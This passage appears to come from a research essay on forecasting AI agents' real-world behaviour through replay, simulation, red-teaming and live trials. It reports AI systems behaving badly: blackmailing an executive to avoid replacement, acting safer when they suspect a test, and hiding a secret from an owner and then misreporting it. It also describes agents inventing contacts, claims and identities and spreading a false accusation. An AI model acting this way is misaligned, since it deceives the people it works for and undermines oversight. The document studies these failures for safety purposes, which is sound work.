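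This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. A model may not consider the question without being prompted, so the researchers also looked for signs of it in GPT-5.2's reasoning. In 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming, the model explicitly reasoned that its alignment was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. More general reasoning about being graded or monitored appeared in 62% of the scheming tests, but in about 0.1% of both real and replayed conversations.

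For chat with GPT-5.2, this is strong evidence that replay looks like real use to the model. The evidence for newer coding agents is less reassuring. OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's replayed tasks and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original runs. Several different models had produced the original runs, so the gap may partly reflect how often Astra thinks about tests in any setting. OpenAI considers the judge's 43% a better guide. It also found that Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on tasks where neither model mentioned a test. But a model can suspect a test without saying so. Comparing Astra's replays with its own real work would be more convincing.

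Evaluation awareness seems to be a growing problem. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra did.

### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with its newer models and compared the results with the rates in real use.

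Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that predictions based on public WildChat conversations had a mean error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is modest, but surprising for conversations two or three years out of date. Replaying WildChat conversations even produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate.

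Outsiders can also use WildChat to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of its conversations with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, which invents high-stakes situations. The two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of these models the same way. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether this is because ordinary chat reveals something about dangerous behaviour or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

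Predictions were much worse for the six categories most closely related to agents, such as promising to work in the background or lying about tools. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Public data of this kind is therefore least useful for predicting how autonomous models will behave.

### An agent with no past traffic

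To forecast an unrestricted agent's behaviour by replaying past conversations, researchers would need records of a similar agent at work, and no large, representative collection exists. Replaying ordinary ChatGPT conversations with a model that does not refuse requests would show how often it helps with the harmful requests that ordinary users make. But people who sought out such a model would ask for different things, and an agent working alone for weeks would face situations that do not arise in chats.

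Even with good records, it is not clear where a replay should start. OpenAI starts from a user's message, but an agent told to earn money online may receive only one message in a month. Starting from that message would mean simulating the whole month. Starting halfway through would show what the new model does after an older agent has opened a shop, chosen the goods and found the first customers. The new model might never have reached that point, or might have used a stolen bank login to get there.

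The rate for a single step is also a poor guide to a long run. If an agent has a 0.01% chance of doing something seriously harmful at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such action over 5,000 steps is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39%. But steps are rarely independent. An agent that has invented one false identity has a reason to invent another, as the agent in AISI's test did when a maintainer refused its malicious code. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but that result was preliminary and concerned forecasting rates across all their users' conversations.

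Like the simulated marketplace, replay shows almost nothing about how the world would respond to the agent. The tool simulator may give a plausible reply, but a real payment company or maintainer might give many others. If the simulated maintainer had accepted the malicious code, the agent would have had no reason to invent a reviewer. The record of the original run helps only while the new agent does roughly what the old one did.

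Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not "evidence of robustness to any step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what a model can do or use. Removing an agent's refusals, giving it a bank account and leaving it online without supervision would be several such changes at once.

Replay could still help measure how likely a model is to make a particular choice at a known decision point. Anthropic did this on a small scale when it replayed parts of Claude Mythos 5's attack. Researchers could collect many such moments from different incidents and test every new model on them before release. They would learn how often it makes the same bad choice, but only for choices an earlier agent has faced. They would also have trouble checking the forecast afterwards, because a person who runs an unrestricted agent privately has no obligation to share the logs.

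## How far do results from a simulated environment carry over to the real one?

Replay starts from a real conversation, so researchers have to invent only what follows the new model's first action. For an agent with no past traffic, they have to build everything it will encounter, including the shops, inboxes, customers and passwords. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between an agent's results in simulation and in the real world. It can arise because the simulator is inaccurate or because the model behaves differently when its environment looks simulated.

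### Four ways for a simulator to be wrong

Engineers who train robots in simulation have worked on this problem for years. They usually describe the robot's situation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices that follow one another:

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma)$$

S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. R is the reward for each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. In the simplest version of this model, the agent can see the whole state, but an agent on the internet never can, so its observations must be modeled separately.

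For the agent told to earn money online, the state includes its inventory, its bank balance and what its customers think of it. It observes only web pages and messages, from which it may learn little about its customers' opinions. Changing a price is an action. The transition to a new state occurs when a customer then buys, complains or leaves. The reward might be the profit at the end of the month.

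Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply this scheme to language models. They define the gap for a policy π, meaning the agent's way of choosing actions, as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

where ψ is one measure of performance, taken in the simulation (s) and in reality (r). An agent that completes 80% of its tasks in simulation and 60% in reality has a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap depends on the agent as well as the simulator. If a simulated shop handles refunds wrongly, an agent that never gives refunds will be unaffected. A gap of zero doesn't prove that the simulator is accurate either, since two errors can cancel out.

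The table gives a typical mistake for each part of the scheme, with examples for the money-earning agent.

| Part | Typical mistake in the simulator | What the agent might meet in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The text is cleaner than real text. | Customers make typing errors or write in another language. |
| Actions | Every tool is distinct and well described. | Two payment tools have almost the same name, and one has no instructions. |
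| Transitions | Every action works immediately. | A payment request times out, and the agent can't tell whether the money moved. |
| Rewards | The score leaves out costs. | A sale brings in less than the fees and the computing time it required. |

Changing only the language of a request can make a model much less reliable. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers gave models the same requests in several languages. The models often understood a request and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in the user's language where the software expected English. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B, a Chinese open-weight model, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. Testing only in English would have made Qwen look like the more reliable of the two.

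Most of the paper proposes future research. It recommends domain randomisation, a technique from robotics in which the simulator's details vary at random, so that an agent can't succeed by relying on one version of them. This should help with typing errors and timeouts, which a programmer can anticipate, but it is less useful against events nobody has thought of.

Rewards are especially hard to simulate for language models, because an agent may be pursuing something other than the score. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to get past a check that the scorer did not make. A simulator with the correct scoring rules would have reproduced this behaviour only if it had also given the agents the same reason to misunderstand those rules.

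### How mismatches add up

If each step in a simulation has an independent 99% chance of matching reality, the chance that all n steps match is 0.99^n. That is about 37% for 100 steps, 5% for 300, and practically zero for a deployment of 5,000 steps.

This makes simulation look worse than it is, because many mismatches do not matter. A simulated web page may show the date in a different format without affecting what the agent does. If only one mismatch in 20 affects the outcome, the chance of avoiding all the important ones over n steps is 0.9995^n, or about 95% for 100 steps, 86% for 300 and 8% for 5,000. A forecast also rarely needs every step to be right. A simulator can estimate a shop's average sales well without predicting what any particular customer will buy.

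The calculation can also be too optimistic because it counts a mismatch as a single event. One mismatch may change everything that follows, so that the real agent spends the rest of the month on problems that never arose in the simulation. Two comparisons between simulated and real results show each kind of mismatch.

### Lights that had not gone out yet

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, sent the same commands to simulated smart lights and to real ones in a home, where a camera recorded the results. Each trial checked the light a fraction of a second or so after the command. The simulator passed all 240 trials. In 42 of them, the camera showed that the real light had not yet obeyed, although every light had obeyed by the time it settled.

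The researchers call a simulated pass followed by a real failure a false clearance, and define its risk as

$$\text{false clearance risk} = P(\text{fails in reality} \mid \text{passes in simulation})$$

This risk was 17.5% at the early check and zero at the later one. The first figure depends on how soon the researchers checked, so it is not a failure rate for smart lights. The delay would be harmless for most purposes, but an agent that checked at once and acted on what it saw could make a mistake.

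The researchers then tried a second simulator. It agreed with the first in every case that both could evaluate, and it missed the same delays. The two agreed because both had left out the same thing, so their agreement was not the confirmation that people often take such agreement to be. Similarly, running the money-earning agent in two simulated marketplaces would add little evidence if both had the same kind of polite, predictable customers.

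Real measurements were more useful. The researchers used earlier trials to estimate how often the software's passes would fail in an arrangement they had not yet physically measured, in which opening a door switched on a lamp. Their forecasts beat a simpler baseline in all 11 sessions. In the larger group, which had eight sessions, the forecasts had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.088, compared with 0.200 for the baseline. A table of each device's past delays did better than both in that group, scoring 0.034. All the evidence on prediction comes from one home. The 200 trials at two other sites produced no false clearances, either in what the devices reported or in their final state.

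On the internet, an action may pass an early check and fail a later one. A customer's payment can go through today and be reversed next month, and a marketplace can accept a listing and remove it later. A simulation that ends when the sale is complete would count both as successes.

### A simulated vending machine and a real one

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, created Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine business. The model orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and other software simulates the customers. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with a net worth of $2,217.93 and OpenAI's o3-mini with $906.86. A person who played the same game finished with $844.05, but one person is a weak basis for comparison.

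In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. *Project Vend* reports that the agent lost money and that Anthropic would not hire it to run an office vending business.

Many of Claudius's losses came from conversations with customers, who were Anthropic employees. They started trying to make it misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. They persuaded it to issue discount codes, reduce prices it had already quoted and give some items away. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this was a good point and announced it would end the discounts, but was offering them again within days.

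Another employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small, very heavy block of metal that people buy as a novelty. Others then wanted one, and Claudius began selling "specialty metal items", often below cost because it had quoted prices without checking them. The largest fall in the shop's value came from a big purchase of metal cubes. Andon Labs later bought a laser machine to engrave them. The 0.99 calculation understates this kind of mismatch, in which one joke affected the shop's stock, its losses and eventually its operators' equipment.

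Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told PYMNTS that the agent performed differently outside the simulation mainly because real customers could interact with it. The simulation had no equivalent of these conversations, so randomly varying its prices or demand would not have revealed the problem.

Claudius also made mistakes that customers did not cause. When one offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told people to send payments to an account it had made up.

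In one simulated run, a Claude model wrongly believed that its orders had arrived, decided to close the business, and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In the real shop, Claudius invented an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' address, and promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products. Nobody could have predicted these particular errors from the simulated runs, but a reader of those runs would have had good reason to expect that an agent left running for weeks might lose track of what was true.

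The comparison is an imperfect test of the simulator because the best simulated result and the real shop came from different versions of Claude, and the real result covers only one shop over one month. The real shop was also partly simulated. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool couldn't send real emails. The shop's customers were also unusual in that they included people who test AI systems for a living.

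In phase two, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It had new tools, including one that always showed what it had paid for each item, and instructions to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic's December report on this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), found that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. The shop had also expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic gave Claudius, the agent running its shop, a chief executive, which was another agent based on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the chief executive approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of its chief executive. Many customers had also grown tired of asking for deals, so better models don't explain all of the improvement. A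 simulation with customers whose behavior never changed would have missed part of it.

Some employees then tried other tricks. One nearly got the agents to agree to buy onions in January at a preset price, which a 1958 US law forbids. Another convinced Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had been elected chief executive. When Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal, reporters talked it into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic concluded that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far".

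### A shop and a café

By June 2026, Petersson doubted that people could run the office vending machine much better than the agent did. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports this opinion without figures. It also describes a test in which about 25 journalists at Fortune asked another Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter of authorisation. But when dozens of requests arrived together, it lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before.

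Andon Labs has also opened larger businesses. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Its agent, Luna, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. After five months, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported sales of about $20,000 and Claude usage charges of about the same amount. In Stockholm, a Gemini agent called Mona has run a café since mid-April 2026. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) and Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) give the café's early figures.

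| | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|
| Period | First five months | First few weeks |
| Starting budget | $100,000 | About $21,000 |
| Sales | About $20,000 | About $5,700 |
| Budget left | About $60,000 | Less than $5,000 |

These losses are weaker evidence against the agents than they look, because new shops and cafés have high set-up costs and no human manager ran a similar business for comparison. Mona did arrange electricity and internet, advertise for staff and obtain a permit for outdoor seating.

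The detailed mistakes are more informative, and some fit the formal scheme closely. In photos of the floor, Luna kept mistaking an electrical socket cover for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to pick it up, which is an error of observation. The clerk sometimes ignored Luna's messages telling him to check something in the back room because he didn't want to leave the shop unattended, which a simulator would get wrong if its workers always obeyed.

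A simulation could have revealed other mistakes. According to Andon Labs' own account, relayed by Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of the limited text the model can process at once. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar lapse by Luna, which wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it while a worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. A long enough simulation could have exposed both memory failures.

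The real businesses also have human oversight. Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own policy, reviewed its recommendation to dismiss the worker, and carried out the dismissal itself. It has stepped in several other times when Luna overlooked employment law. The results therefore come from an agent with human help, and an agent without it might have done worse. According to etailment, Petersson has seen more ruthless models earn more in tests, so Luna's lenient management may be little evidence of how another model would treat its staff.

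### Simulated customers

Claudius's problems could have been specific to Anthropic's staff. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested simulated customers on a larger scale. They used τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, in which a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer instead in 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 language models on the same tasks. The customer service agent was GPT-5.2 in both cases.

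GPT-5.2, acting as the agent, succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers. It did better with customers simulated by most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The simulated customers tended to provide all the necessary details at once and to cooperate when the agent made a mistake. Human customers more often left details out, and some lost their temper. The table compares human customers with those simulated by GPT-4o.

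| Share of customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The error differs from one simulator to another, so subtracting 14 points from every simulated result would not reliably correct it. The agent did worse with four models trained specially to imitate users or people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. In a small trial, the researchers told one model how people behave. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale of 0 to 100.

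τ-bench scores a conversation by checking whether the shop's or airline's database ends in the expected state, and its scores also often disagreed with the human customers' judgments. When it scored a conversation as a failure, the customer judged it a success 70.6% of the time. Customers also judged a third of the conversations it scored as successes to be failures or only partly successful. So even the 63.6% is a poor measure of how many customers were satisfied.

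Participants were paid to pretend to be customers, and none risked missing a real flight. Real customers may be less patient, which would make the true gap larger. The people in the study also wanted the agent's help, whereas an agent that contacts strangers to sell them something would meet more suspicion. Simulated strangers as polite as GPT-4o would make such an agent look more persuasive than it is.

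### Simulated societies

An agent online for months would also deal with people who influence one another. Researchers have tried to reproduce such groups by having many language models interact. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, O'Brien and colleagues put 25 language-model agents in a simulated town and gave one the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The invitation spread from agent to agent, and five of the 12 invited agents came. Human judges found the agents' behaviour believable, but that does not show that the simulation could predict how many people would go to a real party.

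The strongest evidence that simulations are accurate concerns individuals. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The model then answered a social survey on behalf of each person, and its answers matched theirs 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The simulated people answered separately, so the result does not show that a thousand of them would spread a rumour or organise a boycott as the real thousand would.

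Experiments on groups of models have been more abstract. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired models and rewarded them for choosing the same name for something. The population came to agree on one name without central direction, and a committed minority could later replace it. People in similar laboratory games have behaved in much the same way. Such games have a few options and a clear reward for agreeing, so they are easier to reproduce in a simulation than an argument on a public forum.

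In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg reviewed this field and found that many researchers had checked their simulations only by judging whether the behaviour seemed believable. In 2026, Solopova and colleagues found that models were poor stand-ins for students in crisis simulations, and Zhou and colleagues found too little variation among simulated customers.

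Lack of variation among simulated people makes it especially hard to forecast what an agent could do without being stopped. In AISI's test, the outcome depended on one maintainer who refused a malicious change and one outsider who publicly warned about it. A simulated society could closely match average opinion and still contain nobody that suspicious, or nobody who would think to ask a vending machine for tungsten. Simulated societies are therefore better for suggesting how a group might react than for estimating how often it would react that way.

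### When a model suspects a test

A perfect copy of the internet would still leave the other source of error, a model that behaves differently because it suspects a test.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put models in charge of a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the situation was a test. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

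Claude's blackmail rate was 55.1% when it said the situation was real and 6.5% when it called it a test. Because these rates differ so much, the overall rate can change even if the model's inclinations do not. If Claude called the situation a test in half of the runs, the overall rate would be 0.5 × 55.1% + 0.5 × 6.5%, or about 31%. If a later version behaved the same way given each belief but recognised the test in 90% of runs, the rate would be about 11%. The developer would see blackmail fall by almost two-thirds, even though the model was just as likely to do it when it thought the situation was real.

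That calculation treats the stated belief as the cause. The experiment can't establish this, because Anthropic did not assign the beliefs at random. Claude may have called the situation real more often in runs where something else had already inclined it towards blackmail. What it wrote may also differ from what influenced its choice.

Other experiments manipulated models' awareness of being tested more directly. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, changed whether a model's written reasoning treated the situation as a test. Covert misbehaviour decreased when it did and increased when it did not. For its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with recognising artificial situations, and misbehaviour increased in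 some tests. The suppression could also have affected the model in other ways, but results from the different methods all suggest that recognising a test can make a model look safer than it is.

Models can often easily tell when they are being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 correctly identified nearly all of the company's traditional tests as tests. Making a test more realistic makes it harder to recognize, but every detail has to be plausible. Even in Anthropic's real shop, the AI shopkeeper Claudius discovered that its supposed email was actually Slack, an office messaging service.

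A model can also make the opposite mistake and take reality for a test, as Claude did when it treated real companies' systems as part of an exercise. Claudius did something similar after the episode with the blue blazer. It noticed that the date was 1 April and recorded an imaginary meeting in which Anthropic's security staff explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke.

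A model that believes it is being tested seems to become more or less dangerous depending on what it thinks the test rewards. In the blackmail scenario, a model that suspected a test could reasonably guess that the right answer was to do no harm. The same suspicion removes a reason to stop in a capture-the-flag exercise, where the right answer is to break in. So a forecaster can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour will be worse than test behaviour.

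An agent on the internet would also have good reason to suspect that what it encounters is staged, and it would sometimes be right. Security teams set up fake systems, called honeypots, to attract and study intruders, and scammers run fake shops.

Researchers could address the uncertainty by telling the model in a random half of each scenario's runs that the systems are live, and in the other half that they are simulated, then reporting a separate rate for each half. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, explicitly telling the model that the machine was on the public internet changed its behaviour. The method works only as long as models believe such statements, and models that learn from published accounts of these tests will have more reason to doubt what they are told.

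## What can red-teaming and limited live trials establish?

Red-teaming can be informative without an accurate copy of the internet, because red-teamers only have to find one way for an agent to fail. A limited live trial does not need a copy either, because the people and systems in it are real. A group based mainly at Northeastern University combined the two methods in early 2026.

### One success and many failures

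A red team first decides what counts as a failure, such as an agent revealing its owner's private email. The team gives the agent the tools it would have in normal use, then tries to cause the failure by any means the rules allow. It keeps transcripts and checks what happened on the computers, because the agent's own report may be wrong.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts and virtual computers and connected them to private chat servers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and used OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a model tools, memory and a schedule. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents normally or tried to break them, and found at least ten significant security breaches. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another person asked an agent to keep a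 secret from its owner, and the agent disabled its own email program to hide it. It reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message in the mailbox.

A single observed failure shows that the agent can fail that way in that setup, even if many other attempts did not produce the failure. Shapira and colleagues chose the method for this reason, and say they did not try to estimate failure rates.

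A failed search for a weakness proves much less than a successful one. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded. If the study had stopped after the early attempts, readers might have concluded that the agents could reliably recognise their owners. In another test, an agent refused more than 14 variations of a harmful request. One tester thought up these variations, so Wilson's formula for estimating a failure rate does not apply to them. Even if the agent had refused 14 requests sampled at random from those it would meet in use, the formula would allow a failure rate as high as 22%.

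Counting successful attacks does not give a useful frequency. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts to defeat the safeguards of 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and that every model was vulnerable. Dividing harmful behaviours by attempts gives 3.4%, but this rate depends as much on which attacks the testers tried as on the models. If the testers had made another 1.8 million attempts that all failed, the rate would have halved even though the models were the same.

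### Estimating rare failures from near misses

To estimate how often a model will fail, researchers need a sample of inputs that resembles real use, and a way to learn from inputs that have not yet caused a failure. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it refuses today might produce a harmful answer once in a thousand tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability, *p*. It measures how close a query comes to causing a failure, even if the failure never occurs in the test.

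Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain worse ones. To forecast how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores, they assume that the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

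They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment of *n* queries, the worst should be about as bad as the score that one query in *n* exceeds. Setting S equal to 1/n gives that score, Q(n), and reversing the conversion gives the forecast probability:

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$$

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 100. For simplicity, fitting the line to those two points instead of ten gives *a* ≈ −3.32 and *b* ≈ −11.98.

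| Number of queries | Probability for the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 32% | Forecast |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see no failure. But a deployment of 100,000 queries is forecast to include one that triggers a failure about a third of the time it is asked.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used a small part of a large set of queries to forecast the worst query in the rest. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Many misses were between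 two tiny probabilities, which matter less. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

The study came closest to testing an agent's decisions with multiple-choice questions. A model given one of 100,000 sets of instructions chose between two actions, one of which might gain it power or keep it from being switched off. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 when nothing in the test had made the model favour the bad action, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. A model's answer to such a question may also differ from what it would do with control of a real server.

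The method assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when this is false, and they note that attackers adapt and that people use models in new ways. The assumption is especially doubtful for an autonomous agent, because its earlier actions affect what it encounters next. For example, an agent that has started selling stolen goods will receive messages that an agent running a legal shop would not.

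### When the test lacks a kind of input

The forecast can fail even when the distribution stays the same. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested it on real user prompts from WildChat labeled "toxic", measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. The models came from only two families and faced the same kind of prompts, so this is weaker evidence than eleven independent failures, but it is still a bad result for a method meant to give warning.

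Schwarzer and Niekum show how a rare kind of input can cause such errors. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the grids contained traps. A test of 96 grids would include no traps about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 1,920 would include about three grids with traps. The agent's results on ordinary grids are a poor guide to how it behaves near a trap, so extrapolating from them does not help. This was the only agent in their experiments, and nobody seems to have published a test of the method on agents that use the internet.

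One proposed solution is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14 on the grids and about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret. A company might do this before a release, but someone who has deliberately removed a model's refusals has little reason to.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, a standard way to study rare events, instead of extrapolation. The researchers make an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often and sample its responses. They then weight each harmful response by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the altered model's. If 20% of the altered model's responses were harmful and their average weight was 1/100,000, the original model's rate would be 0.2/100,000, or two in a million.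 Finding this rate might take only hundreds of samples instead of millions.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) takes a similar approach for a single fixed prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often a model will use extreme amounts of computing resources on prompts from a chosen reference set. These methods produce probabilities, which a red team's search alone cannot. But they need a fixed prompt or a known set of prompts, and nobody can say in advance how often an agent on the internet will meet a suspicious maintainer or find a password left in public.

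### Nine months in the AI Village

A live trial lets real people supply those inputs. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky describes a project that gave 19 models a total of 16 open-ended goals between April and December 2025. Each agent had its own computer, full internet access, a Google account and a group chat with the others. The agents ran for two hours each weekday at first and for four or more by the end.

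The agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, with members of the public helping in the chat. Later, mostly without such help, they sold about $200 of merchandise and recruited 39 people for an experiment, but left out a control group by mistake. One agent's newsletter gained 98 subscribers in a week.

Claude agents promoting their projects tried to send about 300 emails, most containing invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Only dozens arrived, because the other addresses did not exist. A simulation could have revealed the false claims, but if its mail server had accepted every address, it would have greatly exaggerated how many people the agents reached.

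A simulation would also have poorly predicted how recipients would feel. When the organisers asked for "acts of kindness" over the holidays, the agents sent strangers thank-you emails, which some recipients considered spam. Willison recalls that one email infuriated the programmer Rob Pike. The organisers then told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. Tekofsky argues that people could have foreseen each of these problems in general terms, but not how severe they would be or what form they would take.

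Tekofsky calls the results "existence proofs" and warns against generalising from them. The Village ran only one lasting copy of each model, so a habit might come from the model or from that copy's memories. The agents also influenced one another. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, the others believed it, and they all lost more than eight hours. The organisers searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent stated that it intended to make something up and then did so. This count is a minimum, because agents also made false claims without stating that intention. On 31 December, Gemini 3 Pro gave the date as day 274 "in this simulation", another case of a model mistaking reality for a test.

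The agents in *Agents of Chaos* worked alone less than the setup suggests. People started most of their actions, and the agents usually asked for instructions even when told to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may explain part of this. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents respond to people than of what they would do by themselves for a month. (OpenAI's agents needed no such prompting in July.)

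The study did reveal effects on people who had not chosen to take part in a particular test. One agent publicly named six researchers without asking them. In a test after the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as the owner told the same agent to spread a false accusation, and it emailed everyone on its contact list. Several recipients wrote to the researcher within minutes. The agent had also posted about the secret on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, where an agent from outside the laboratory put it on an "arrests" list for stealing a password. The researchers could hardly have written that response into a simulation.

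### How much of Moltbook was human

Moltbook looked like a much larger live trial, but *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) argues that people were responsible for most of what made the site famous. It opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They seemed to found a religion, write manifestos against humanity and invent a private language.

The site made this easy. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled its 1.5 million claimed agents, an average of 88 each. Journalists found that a person could post directly as any agent.

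Li used timing to estimate which agents were acting by themselves. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more on Moltbook, whereas a person can tell it to post at any time. For each agent, Li calculated

$$\text{coefficient of variation} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{average gap}}$$

Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, and classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by people. An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a value of about 0.2. One that posts after gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a value of about 1.3.

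| Classification | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | 15.3% |
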